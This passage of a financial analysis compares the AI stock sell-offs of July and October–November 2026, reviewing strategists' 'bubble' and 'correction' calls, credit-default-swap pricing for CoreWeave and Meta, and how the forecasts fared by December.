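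They then tried to remove the effect of technology from the Nasdaq Composite's price. They estimated how the index had moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity before each boom, and tested for a bubble only in the part of the price that these could not explain. They found a dot-com bubble between December 1999 and March 2000, though the evidence was weak and disappeared in some versions of the test. They found none for 2020 to 2025, when the index was on average about 17% below the level their model predicted.

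This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the model treats investment in technology as a sign of real value. If companies build too many data centres, the overbuilding itself makes share prices look justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of feedback and say their result does not prove there was no speculation. Their data also end in December 2025, before the record quarter for chip shares.

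Wang and Chen argue for judging each part of the AI industry separately, and they find "localized bubble dynamics". In May 2026 they were most worried about highly valued private AI developers, speculative data-centre projects and software companies with thin profits, and less worried about the big chip suppliers. But chip shares crashed in July, which suggests that an industry can make real profits and still be risky to own. Research described in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) also finds a serious risk of a correction, whether or not there was a bubble.

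### Railways and memory chips

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is a closer match for the AI construction boom. Railway investment reached about 7% of national output in 1847, a far larger share than telecoms in 2000 or AI in 2026. Railway shares had peaked in 1845, and by 1850 they had lost roughly two-thirds of their value. Building continued after the peak because companies had already signed contracts and shareholders had promised the money. The hyperscalers' purchase commitments could similarly keep data-centre spending high after share prices fall, so record spending doesn't prove that share prices are safe. The comparison is weaker for what the spending leaves behind, because railway lines last for generations, much longer than AI chips.

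The best precedent for the shares that fell most in July is probably the memory industry's boom and bust of 2018. Micron earned $11.51 a share that year, and its shares looked very cheap even at their peak of a little over $60, about five times profit. They then lost about half their value in seven months, and two years later profit had fallen 79%, to $2.37 a share. The shares could drop this far without a mania beforehand because investors saw that the shortage was ending and sold before profits fell. Micron's shares were back above their 2018 peak by the end of 2020, whereas Cisco's took 25 years to regain their dot-com peak.

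## Who said the bubble had burst, and who disagreed?

Few commentators said outright between late June and mid-August 2026 that the AI bubble had burst. Most strategists at large banks called the fall a correction or a rotation. Others thought shares were still too expensive, and some thought profits justified the prices. They disagreed less than they seemed to in the headlines, because people used "burst" to mean different things. Someone who called July a healthy correction could expect the same future for memory-chip shares as someone who called it the end of a bubble.

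### What people meant by "burst"

| Meaning of "burst" | Had it happened by mid-August? |
|---|---|
| Chip shares fall 20% or more from their peak | Yes, on 17 July |
| Prices fall and stay down for years | Too early to know |
| Hyperscalers cut their AI spending | No, and Amazon had just raised its plan |
| The technology turns out not to be useful | No, and hardly anyone predicted it |

One article mixed these meanings. On 17 July an Australian site ran the headline *AI bubble pops* (MacroBusiness, 2026), but the article described a "technical correction" of 16% in chip shares and said the cycle might have further to run.

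The Chinese writer Xu Liang set a much stricter test. In *AI股回调与2000年互联网泡沫历史比较* (Huxiu, 2026), published on 7 August, Xu argued that a 20% fall does not prove that a bubble has burst, but that five developments together would:

- Several cloud companies cut their AI spending for at least two quarters in a row and blame weak AI revenue or idle equipment.
- People use AI more, but the price of computing and the share of processors in use both fall.
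- Chip and server makers face cancelled orders, growing stocks of unsold goods and slower payment, all at once.
- Data-centre firms and start-ups that rely on outside funding default or stop expanding.
- Falling share prices lead to layoffs and spending cuts, which lower demand further.

Xu saw only a correction by the end of July. But this test is slow. Even if the hyperscalers had started cutting right after their July results, their accounts would not have shown two quarters of cuts until early 2027, and share prices would probably have fallen long before then. Xu also thought some shares might never regain their peaks even if AI did well, including those of suppliers whose profits depend on a shortage. Memory makers are such suppliers, so for their shares Xu's "correction" was close to what others called a burst bubble.

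Dhaval Joshi, a London strategist who had recently left the research firm BCA, defined a bubble as a market in which investors can make a fortune within months and lose it all just as fast. *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his theory that AI had produced a "rolling sequence of bubbles", first in software shares, then in silver and then in chips. This would explain why no single fall had brought down the whole market. By Joshi's definition, the chip bubble had not finished bursting, because at its low on 29 July the PHLX Semiconductor Index was still more than 40% above its level at the end of 2025. He agreed that the fall had further to go.

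### Those who said it had burst

By 30 July, David Llewellyn-Smith, the editor of MacroBusiness, was more certain that the bubble had burst. In *Put a cork in the AI bubble. It's done* (MacroBusiness, 2026), he argued that the bubble was in chip shares, not in the hyperscalers that buy the chips, which matches the pattern of losses in July. His claim would be right if chip shares stayed far below their June peak for years, but "it's done" gives no deadline for judging it. Llewellyn-Smith is also chief strategist of an investment fund, and his site charges for subscriptions, so he gains from a reputation for bold market calls.

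Nick Beams of the World Socialist Web Site wrote on 28 July that the bubble was "starting to rapidly deflate". He argued that investors had valued the hyperscalers as future monopolies, but that Chinese developers with similar, cheaper models would prevent any monopoly. He also pointed to a report that Nvidia was discussing $250 billion of funding for an OpenAI data-centre project, which would mean Nvidia was financing its own customer. Beams would be right if competition lowered AI prices so far that the hyperscalers stopped building, but he didn't say when this would happen. The site has a political reason, but not a financial one, to see crises in capitalism.

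John Rapley was less certain than his headline implied, writing on 13 July "if the AI bubble has truly burst". He also raised a cause that few others discussed, the export controls that the US government put on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on the day SpaceX launched its share sale. The government later lifted them, but Rapley thought foreign customers had realised that Washington could cut them off, and had begun to use Chinese models as well. Developers' switch from subscriptions to charging by the token gave businesses another reason to look for cheaper models.

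If Rapley was right, the revenue of American AI developers would slow within a few quarters, and the Magnificent Seven would suffer more than the chipmakers. He noted that most of the seven had peaked around the start of June. But between the S&P 500's early-June record and its return to that level, the seven lost 9%, while AI shares in general lost about 15%, according to Fidelity's *A bullish broadening beyond the Mag 7* (2026).

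Peter Schiff was more certain than Rapley that SpaceX's listing had marked the peak, though he sells gold and gives such warnings often.

### Those who expected a bigger fall

On 30 June, the day before the July slide in chip shares began, Bank of America repeated its year-end target of 7,100 for the S&P 500, the lowest of any big Wall Street bank and about 5% below that week's close. It also warned of a "snapback" in valuations, Ma (2026) reported in *The stock market is about to suffer a ‘snapback’*. The bank's analysts had seen a sudden jump in the shares that were already most expensive relative to profit, and similar jumps had come before such falls in the past. They also noted that companies were turning less of their profit into free cash flow because the hyperscalers were spending so much.

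Their third reason was that they expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates three times in 2026. In earlier cycles, however, shares usually kept rising and peaked six to twelve months after the first increase, which weakens the case for a fall by December. The analysts replied that shares were more expensive than they had been before the first increase in any cycle except the one that began in 1999, but one precedent is weak evidence.

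The bank had also set the 7,100 target long before the warning, in November 2025. The target then implied a gain of about 5%, and the bank gave a possible range of 5,500 to 8,500, according to investingLive (2025). The S&P 500 then rose above the target. ThinkAdvisor's *BofA's Strategist Takes 'Flak' for Street-Low S&P 500 Call* (2026) describes how Savita Subramanian, the strategist responsible, kept it even as several rivals raised theirs. At 7,100, the index would still have gained nearly 4% for the year.

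Subramanian was not predicting a collapse in AI spending either. The bank recommended financial, energy and materials companies partly because AI construction would support them, according to Newsquawk's *BofA stays bearish on S&P 500*. One of her worries was that AI might work so well that it replaced many workers, who would then have less to spend, hurting the companies that sell to them. The Miami Herald reported that she told clients investors therefore had to "pick a side".

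Other analysts at Bank of America had different views. Paul Ciana, who studies price charts, thought the S&P 500 could drop below 7,000 in the summer and then recover by the end of the year, according to iTiger's *Bank of America Warns of Potential Summer Stock Market Retreat*. Söderlund (2026) reported in *BofA tror på revansch för spöade techaktier* that the bank considered the fall in technology shares temporary and expected it to reverse in the autumn.

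Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief investment strategist, advised investors in July to get out of risky assets for the summer. His gauge of how heavily investors had bet on rising prices stood at a record 9.6, according to 许 in *夏季或是撤退良机，美银Hartnett*. Once nearly everyone has bought, few people are left to push prices higher. Hartnett's greatest fear was that the hyperscalers would cut AI spending and their shares would still fail to reach new highs. He also set two price levels for a fund that holds the Magnificent Seven. He said a fall below $65 would drag down other shares that depend on economic growth, and a rise above $70 would be a signal to buy. The two levels are only about 8% apart, so one volatile month could trigger both.

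The consultancy Capital Economics saw "excessive froth" in the wild price swings. It noted that daily falls as large as the Kospi's in June had previously happened only in bear markets. That is a reason to worry, but like Torsten Slok's warning about slow returns, it doesn't include a price or a date.

Steve Eisman thought investors had chosen the wrong AI companies. In an interview for *Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI stocks* (Tully, 2026), he mocked SpaceX for being valued at over 100 times its revenue, which was about the same as a breakfast-cereal maker's. He called its Grok model "a third-tier product" and said the outlook for the hyperscalers was worsening fast. SpaceX shares soon fell sharply. But Eisman's doubts about the hyperscalers did not help investors much in July, when chip and storage shares lost far more than the hyperscalers' did. His claim about the wrong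 AI stocks can't be tested without a list of the right ones and a date by which to judge them. Eisman also hosts a weekly investment podcast, which benefits from strong opinions.

### Those who saw a correction or a rotation

Morgan Stanley's Mike Wilson made the most detailed case for a rotation. In *Next Leg of the Bull Market?* (Wilson, 2026), from 6 July, he said chip shares were losing momentum but that this did not mean the AI cycle was over. A week later, in *What’s Fueling Stocks After the AI Trade* (Wilson, 2026), he called the fall "not the end of the cycle, but a reset".

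Wilson started with the share of analysts' forecast changes that were upward, minus the share that were downward. If 90 out of 100 changes are upward, the measure stands at 80% and can't rise much further, however good the news. Chip companies were close to the measure's historical limit, so even excellent results could no longer surprise investors much. Wilson also noticed that the hyperscalers' shares had been lagging the chipmakers', which he didn't think could last because the chipmakers depend on the hyperscalers' spending. Then, in the same week that the chip index fell 11.4% over two days, Meta said it would sell spare computing capacity to other companies. Wilson thought the announcement made investors less sure that spending would rise steadily.

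Wilson's team advised clients to hold fewer memory shares, according to *Chip stocks stumble* (Daum, 2026). On 27 July, in *A More Selective Stock Market* (Wilson, 2026), he predicted that chipmakers would do worse than hyperscalers and that shares would have a "positive finish to 2026". If he meant a gain for the calendar year, the S&P 500 only had to end above about 6,850, so even Subramanian's bearish forecast of 7,100 was consistent with his prediction.

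By August, Wilson was saying that investors no longer rewarded AI spending on faith, but that the growth in profits and infrastructure would survive. In *‘Show Me the Money,’ Market Tells Companies* (Wilson, 2026), he added that companies now had to raise their forecasts of free cash flow as well as profit. His view depended on AI spending and profits continuing to grow, but he did not say by how much or for how long. His evidence included the 25% of S&P 500 companies that had reported measurable benefits from AI, up from 14% a year earlier. The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* objected that this figure relied on companies' own statements and that independent evidence was less favorable.

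The index company MSCI also saw the sell-off as investors leaving a crowded trade. In the five weeks to 28 July, its index of AI hardware companies lost about 20%, while its index of AI software applications gained 11%. In *A Crowded Trade Unwinds, but the AI Growth Story Does Not* (MSCI, 2026), it argued that fear of overspending could not be the main cause, because hardware companies' sales had grown by 35% and their capital expenditure by only 13%. But investors were worried about spending by the chipmakers' customers, which was why the chipmakers' sales were growing so fast. MSCI had also just launched the AI indexes it used as evidence, so it gains if investors decide they need them.

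J.P. Morgan Private Bank called the sell-off "a reset, not a reckoning" on 31 July. Gupta and Roberts (2026), in the bank's article *Rotation, not reckoning*, blamed crowded positions, doubts about AI spending and higher interest rates. They noted that the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year US government bonds had moved by 0.27 percentage points in six weeks. In the textbook example, a rise of that size in the return investors demand lowers the share price by about 5%, perhaps a fifth of the 24% fall in chip shares that they described. They suggested that a useful sign of recovery would be share prices rising again on good results. The bank earns fees from clients who stay invested, and the article carried an advertisement for share trading.

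Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks expected the bull market to continue without chipmakers in the lead. He told Bloomberg, in a report that Fortune republished, that chipmakers had "had their day in the sun", and he thought their profit margins were too far above normal to last. Many small investors disagreed and put a record $12 billion into chip funds in the last week of July.

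The research firm Continuum Economics, in *AI Equities*, also called the fall a correction, but said AI shares and the S&P 500 could fall again if Anthropic and OpenAI put off their stock-market listings from autumn 2026 to 2027. The Swiss fund manager Vontobel, in *Reality check for artificial intelligence*, already thought OpenAI would probably list in 2027.

### Those who thought profits justified the prices

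Ed Yardeni, who runs his own research firm, expected the S&P 500 to end the year at 8,250. He argued that fear of missing out had driven prices in the late 1990s, whereas "fabulous earnings momentum" was driving them in 2026. Vontobel's checklist of warning signs also showed no bubble, though Vontobel marked financing and the number of planned data centres as things to watch.

JPMorgan's Mislav Matejka made the same case for chips. Daum reported that he told clients in early July that the boom was "not peaking anytime soon" because little new supply would arrive before 2028. He preferred chipmakers to hyperscalers, the opposite of Wilson's advice. JPMorgan's forecast for the S&P 500 was 7,800, but the bank saw a high probability of a flash crash in the most popular shares.

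In Seoul, Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities said on 9 July that the Kospi had probably reached "bottom territory". The index was trading at 6.25 times expected profit, slightly less than at its low in the 2008 financial crisis. It then fell by roughly another quarter in three weeks. Byun Jun-ho of IBK Investment & Securities was more cautious and thought chip shares and foreign buying could revive if the big American companies showed in late July that they would spend more on AI. Foreigners bought heavily on 31 July but were selling again on 3 August. Brokers such as Kiwoom earn commissions when clients trade, so they have little reason to tell clients to stay out of the market.

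Joshi replied to the optimists that the profits themselves were inflated. If a memory chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100 during a shortage, the maker earns $70. If new factories push the price down to $60, the maker earns $30 and would need to sell 2.3 times as many chips to make the same total profit. Joshi said he would change his mind if margins returned to normal without hurting total profits. That is a clearer test than most commentators offered, though it could take years.

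Olga Bitel of the investment firm William Blair gave a reason to think the turn might come sooner. Analysts expected chip companies' second-quarter profits to be about 130% higher than a year earlier, and Bitel thought this might be the peak growth rate. She found the growth expected outside chips and energy "lackluster", which would leave investors with fewer good places to move their money. By August, however, Wilson's figures showed the typical American company's profits growing by 15%, the fastest rate since 2021.

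### Which forecasts had a deadline?

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian, Bank of America | S&P 500 at 7,100 | End of 2026 |
| Ciana, Bank of America | S&P 500 could fall below 7,000, then recover | Summer, then end of 2026 |
| JPMorgan | S&P 500 at 7,800 | End of 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | S&P 500 at 8,000 | End of 2026 |
| Yardeni | S&P 500 at 8,250 | End of 2026 |
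| Wilson, Morgan Stanley | Chipmakers do worse than hyperscalers | Several months from late July |
| Joshi | AI capital expenditure peaks | Late 2026 to mid-2027 |
| Matejka, JPMorgan | Little new chip supply | Before 2028 |

The Miami Herald reported the Goldman and Morgan Stanley targets in June.

A bank's self-interest is a poor guide to whether to trust its forecast. Banks generally gain when clients stay invested, and Morgan Stanley (2026) discloses that it does and seeks business with companies its analysts cover. But Bank of America published the lowest target despite having similar interests. Its brokerage sells investment products from affiliated companies, according to Merrill's *Capital Market Outlook* (2026).

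The S&P 500 targets are precise, but they are a poor test of whether AI shares were in a bubble. Chip shares could crash without proving Yardeni wrong, since their July slide hardly touched the S&P 500. A recession could also prove Subramanian right even if there was no AI bubble. The disagreement between Wilson and Matejka over chipmakers and hyperscalers is a better test, because it compares the companies that receive the AI money with the companies that spend it.

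## Did later prices bear out the July verdicts?

By early December 2026, both sides of the July argument had proved wrong about share prices. US indexes set new records between August and October, so the AI rally had not ended in July, at least for the market as a whole. But the recovery didn't last. A deeper and broader fall than July's left the Nasdaq Composite 18% below its October record by 20 November. Memory shares did not follow the same pattern as the indexes, and on 3 December SK Hynix still traded in Seoul at less than half its June record.

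| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 7,609.78 | 27,093.90 | Records before the July sell-off |
| 29 July | – | about 24,400 | July low |
| 13 August | 7,798.99 | – | Record for the S&P 500 |
| 6 October | 7,818.95 | 27,599.79 | Records for both |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 22,617.73 | End of the worst week since April 2025 |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 24,800.05 | After a partial recovery |
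| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 24,187.18 | Preliminary figures |

### From the July low to the October records

The rebound that began in chip shares on 30 July soon spread to the rest of the market. On 4 August the S&P 500 rose 1.8% and passed its June record, helped by strong company profits and cheaper oil, according to Associated Press' *US stocks hit records as AI profits rise* (2026). The Dow set a record the next day. On 13 August the S&P 500 set another, and Sandisk gained 13.7%. The Straits Times' *S&P 500 notches record-high close as US rate-hike worries ease* (2026) links that day's rise to mild inflation figures, which led investors to expect the Federal Reserve not to raise interest rates in September, though it did.

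Investors were relaxed about borrowing that week. CoreWeave, the heavily indebted data-centre firm, raised its spending forecast for the year, and its shares jumped 19%. Two months later, investors were selling the shares because of the company's debts.

Subhani reported on 11 August that many analysts thought the rebound was unlikely to hold. For eight weeks they looked wrong. The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 22 September and another on 5 October, when Nvidia also reached a record close. That day the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5.347%, its highest since April 2002, according to the Korean news site 아이뉴스24. Nvidia's market value approached $6 trillion the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

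The Nasdaq Composite's October record was only 1.9% above its June record, and the S&P 500's was 0.3% above its August record. On 6 October, only 61 Nasdaq-listed shares reached new highs, while 182 reached new lows, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). The Dow was still more than 5% below its August record, a reversal from July, when it was near a record while chip shares fell.

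### The October fall in shares and bonds

AI shares began to fall within days. By 14 October the PHLX Semiconductor Index had fallen six days in a row and was down 7.5% for the month, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% that day. Its bonds also fell, and the yield on those due in 2031 passed 16% the next day.

A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the buyer pays less for the same payments. For example, a five-year bond that pays $9 a year and $100 at the end yields 9% if it costs $100. A buyer who demands 16% will pay only about $77. The company's payments on its existing bonds stay the same, but it will probably have to offer close to 16% on new ones. CoreWeave owed around $50 billion, and replacing all of it at 16% would cost $8 billion a year in interest, out of expected 2026 revenue of nearly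 $13 billion. It would not have to replace all its debt at once, but it was still losing money and planned to spend at least $35 billion that year.

Investors can also protect themselves with credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and if the borrower defaults, the seller covers the loss. In mid-October the fee for CoreWeave reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured debt a year. The fee gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. Suppose a default would cost lenders 60% of their money. Then

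yearly chance of default = yearly fee ÷ share of the loan lost = 10% ÷ 60% ≈ 16.7%

chance of default within five years = 1 − (1 − 0.167)⁵ ≈ 60%

Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) gives almost 63%, presumably because it assumes a slightly different loss. A year earlier the figure was about 30%. The true chance of default was probably lower, because sellers of swaps want a profit for taking the risk, and a rush of buyers can push up the fee. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) describes such a rush for protection against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle.

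The worry spread to much stronger companies. Ma (2026) reported in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* that insurance on Meta's debt reached a record 114.79 basis points on 22 October. In July, the same insurance had cost no more than 78 basis points for Meta, Alphabet or Amazon. By the same arithmetic, Meta's October fee implies about a 9% chance of default over five years, so investors did not expect Meta to fail. They were charging more for its debt, though, and higher borrowing costs give a hyperscaler a reason to build less.

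Higher interest rates may have set off the selling on 14 October, when a bad inflation report briefly pushed the ten-year government yield above 5.30%. The yield fell back by the end of the day as nervous investors bought government bonds, but CoreWeave's shares did not recover. The company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes misunderstands new kinds of technology companies.

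Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist who had warned in June of slow returns, offered a broader explanation. He wrote that computing power cost more than the benefit users got from it, and that growth in token spending had slowed. He also said that venture capital firms had backed 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders. If so, much of the demand depended on investors continuing to fund start-ups. That is a weakness, but start-ups can spend investors' money on something useful, so the figure doesn't prove that the computing power was worth less than it cost.

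### The week to 20 November

November's first big drop came on Thursday the 5th. By early afternoon the S&P 500 was down 3.9%, with every sector lower, and the Nasdaq Composite was in a correction, according to Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The S&P 500 later fell seven days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2020. On the last day, Friday 20 November, it lost 3.7%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.3% and the PHLX Semiconductor Index 10.7%, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 was briefly in a bear market that day, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

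Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to a chart in Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The closing prices in the table above give 18.1% for the Nasdaq Composite and confirm the S&P 500 figure. The Nvidia figure may be too high, because Bomey also puts the company's loss of market value at more than $2.5 trillion, and $2.5 trillion out of nearly $6 trillion is about 42%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) says only that the shares had lost more than 40%.

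#### Debt, elections and export limits

Commentators most often blamed the sell-off on doubts that companies could keep borrowing and spending so much on AI. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, thought investors were giving up the idea that unlimited AI spending could support the stock market, though he did not think the wider bull market was over.

A general rise in interest rates doesn't fit the later prices, because the ten-year government yield fell from about 5.3% in early October to 4.93% on 20 November. In the textbook formula for a share price, a lower government yield should help shares. But the extra interest that lenders wanted from AI companies had risen.

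The US midterm elections of 3 November added a political risk. Candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres won at both state and federal level, and a pause in building would mean fewer chip orders. On 4 November, with many results known, Nvidia fell 3.2% even though the stock market had its best day in three months. That would be consistent with investors thinking the results were bad for data centres but harmless, or even good, for most other companies.

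Members of both parties in Congress were also examining chip export controls, which could limit Nvidia's and AMD's sales. Chip shortages are a less convincing cause. In early October, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand for computing power still exceeded supply, and AMD's shares rose. In the week of the November rout, Nvidia reported very strong demand and raised its revenue forecast for 2027, but its shares fell.

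#### Nvidia's chief executive

Reports from these weeks disagree about whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, was its chief executive, because he resigned in mid-November and returned soon after. The finance chief, Colette Kress, filled in until 23 November, when Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him with immediate effect. He was therefore not chief executive on 20 November, but he was on 4 December.

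*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only days before the board reinstated Huang, its chair had said it "does not intend" to bring him back. President Trump had called for Huang's return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump later said, citing the attorney general, that officials had found nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law. Nvidia's own investigation continued.

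The scandal explains only part of the fall in Nvidia's shares. NPR reported that they had lost more than 25% since it broke in early November. If the total loss since 6 October was 47.5%, then

price before the scandal ÷ price on 6 October ≈ (1 − 0.475) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.70

Nvidia had therefore lost roughly 30% before the scandal, or about 23% if the total loss was 42%. In other bad news on 20 November, Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting, and the shares fell 14%.

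#### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in the largest share sale ever, and they began trading on Thursday 19 November. They rose as high as $115.10 that day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at about $97. On Friday they fell 8.5% to $88.91, which was still 7% above the sale price but 23% below the high.

Some investors had hoped that a successful Anthropic listing would restore confidence in AI stocks. Mark Hackett, a strategist at the insurer Nationwide, thought the listing instead dragged down other AI stocks. It may have done so for a day or two, but the S&P 500 had already fallen five days in a row before Anthropic's shares began trading.

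The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky predicted in the summer that investors would sell chip shares to make room for Anthropic and OpenAI. The 10.7% drop in the chip index the day after Anthropic's debut fits his theory better than anything around SpaceX's listing. But investors who needed cash for the sale would have had to raise it before Friday, and the accounting report gave investors a new reason to sell Nvidia that day.

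### July and November side by side

| | June and July | October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 days for the chip index, 57 for the Nasdaq Composite | 45 days to 20 November |
| Nasdaq Composite | −10% | −18% |
| S&P 500 | −2% by 17 July | −11.6% |
| Dow | Near its record as late as 28 July | About 11% below its August record |
| Nvidia | Little affected until the last week of July | −47.5%, or at least −40% |
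| Chip index's worst day | −7.9% (23 June) | −10.7% (20 November) |
| Hit hardest | Memory makers and other data-centre suppliers | Nvidia, other chipmakers and indebted data-centre firms |
| Credit | Lenders asked for slightly better terms | Investors feared that CoreWeave would default |
| Causes named | Profit-taking, interest rates, TSMC's results, Kimi K3, CXMT, forced selling by funds | Debt-funded spending, elections, export controls, trouble at Nvidia, Anthropic's listing |

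The biggest difference is how widely shares fell. For most of July, investors who left chip shares were buying others, and the S&P 500 hardly moved. It was harder for the index to hold steady in November because Nvidia, by far its largest member, was falling too. On 20 November ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell, though NPR noted that most shares outside technology were rising that day. This is possible because a few large companies can pull down a whole sector.

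South Korea's Kospi fell by more than 5% on both 5 and 20 November, but those losses were mild compared with July, when it fell 10.8% in one day. In July Korean investors had been using borrowed money to bet on two memory makers, but by November the worst trouble was in American companies.

### The recovery and the drop of 4 December

AI shares recovered part of their losses in late November. In the six trading days to 1 December, the Nasdaq Composite gained 9.6% and the S&P 500 7.1%. AMD rose 8.4% on 1 December after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Luke Lango, the investment writer who had defended chip shares after Kimi K3, said selling pressure was running out because bad news no longer pushed prices to new lows.

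On 4 December, Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably be late with its quarterly report to the regulator, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% that day and the S&P 500 1.5%, and Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). An hour before the close, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, but more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In that respect the day looked more like July than November. Lango's remark also still held, since both indexes closed well above their 20 November levels.

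The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 were little changed between late July and early December. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, slightly below its July low of about 24,400. The S&P 500, at 7,297, was about 2% lower than on 17 July, the day chip shares entered a bear market.

### How the July forecasts did

The commentators who said the bubble had burst were wrong about the market as a whole. Peter Schiff wrote on 28 July that SpaceX's June listing appeared to have marked the peak, but the S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and Nvidia all peaked in October. The Nasdaq Composite closed at about 24,800 on the day he wrote. Someone who followed his advice and sold a fund tracking it would have missed an 11% gain by 6 October, but would have been 9% ahead on 20 November and nearly 3% ahead on 4 December.

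David Llewellyn-Smith of MacroBusiness made a narrower claim, that the bubble was in chip shares and was over. Nvidia's record share price in October contradicts that claim. SK Hynix's share price supports it so far, because on 3 December it was about the same as at its July low.

Technology shares rebounded in the autumn, almost exactly as Bank of America had predicted, but the gain lasted only until 6 October. The analysts Subhani cited in August were right that the rebound would not hold, but they gave no date, and anyone who sold immediately missed the October highs.

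| Forecast | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|
| Hartnett: leave risky assets for the summer | The S&P 500 rose about 5% between 17 July and 6 October |
| Ciana: S&P 500 could fall below 7,000 in the summer, then recover | It closed at 6,910 in November and was back above 7,000 by 1 December |
| Continuum Economics: AI shares could fall again if Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their listings | They fell even though Anthropic listed in November |
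| Wilson: chipmakers will do worse than hyperscalers | Unsettled |
| Wilson: shares will finish 2026 higher | On course, with the S&P 500 up about 6.5% for the year |
| Joshi: AI capital expenditure will peak between late 2026 and mid-2027 | Too early to judge |
| Matejka: little new chip supply before 2028 | Too early to judge |

Wilson's first forecast is hard to judge. Nvidia and SK Hynix did very badly in the autumn, as he expected of chipmakers. But chip shares had rebounded strongly from their July low, and Oracle, one of the hyperscalers, also did very badly.

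The year-end targets for the S&P 500 are easier to compare:

| Forecaster | Target | Change needed after 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian, Bank of America | 7,100 | −2.7% |
| JPMorgan | 7,800 | +6.9% |
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | 8,000 | +9.6% |
| Yardeni | 8,250 | +13.1% |

Subramanian was closest with less than four weeks to go. Part of this is luck, since on 6 October JPMorgan's target was almost exactly right and hers was 9% too low. But two of her reasons held up. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and investors came to worry about how much cash the hyperscalers were spending.

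### One long decline or two?

A new record conventionally ends the drawdown before it, so the July and November falls count as separate. The differences between them are a better reason to separate them. The forced selling that deepened the July fall stopped when Citadel bought Situational Awareness's shares. Nvidia, which investors had treated as a refuge in July, led the losses in November. The scandal at Nvidia and the election results came later and played no part in the July fall.

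One reason to treat the falls as a single decline is that the market gained little between them. The Nasdaq Composite's October record was 1.9% above its June record, and many shares were already falling by then. Some shares that fell in July never made a lasting recovery, so their owners experienced a single fall that began in June. SK Hynix was 55% below its June record on 3 December, and SpaceX was 38% below its peak on 12 November.

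Investors also worried about borrowing in both July and November. In July they ordered fewer of the hyperscalers' bonds, and insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record. In October the trouble spread to CoreWeave and then Meta. The Associated Press wrote in November that AI stocks had been swinging for months on fears that expensive borrowing would slow the building of data centres. Lenders' caution in July was an early sign of the problem that later hurt the whole market, though July's falls did not cause November's.

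The best description is probably one long decline in memory shares and two separate falls in the wider market. It also fits the pattern Greenwood and colleagues found in past booms, where shares that crashed had usually kept rising for some time first. In November, Nvidia alone passed their 40% threshold for a crash, but their test applies to whole industries.
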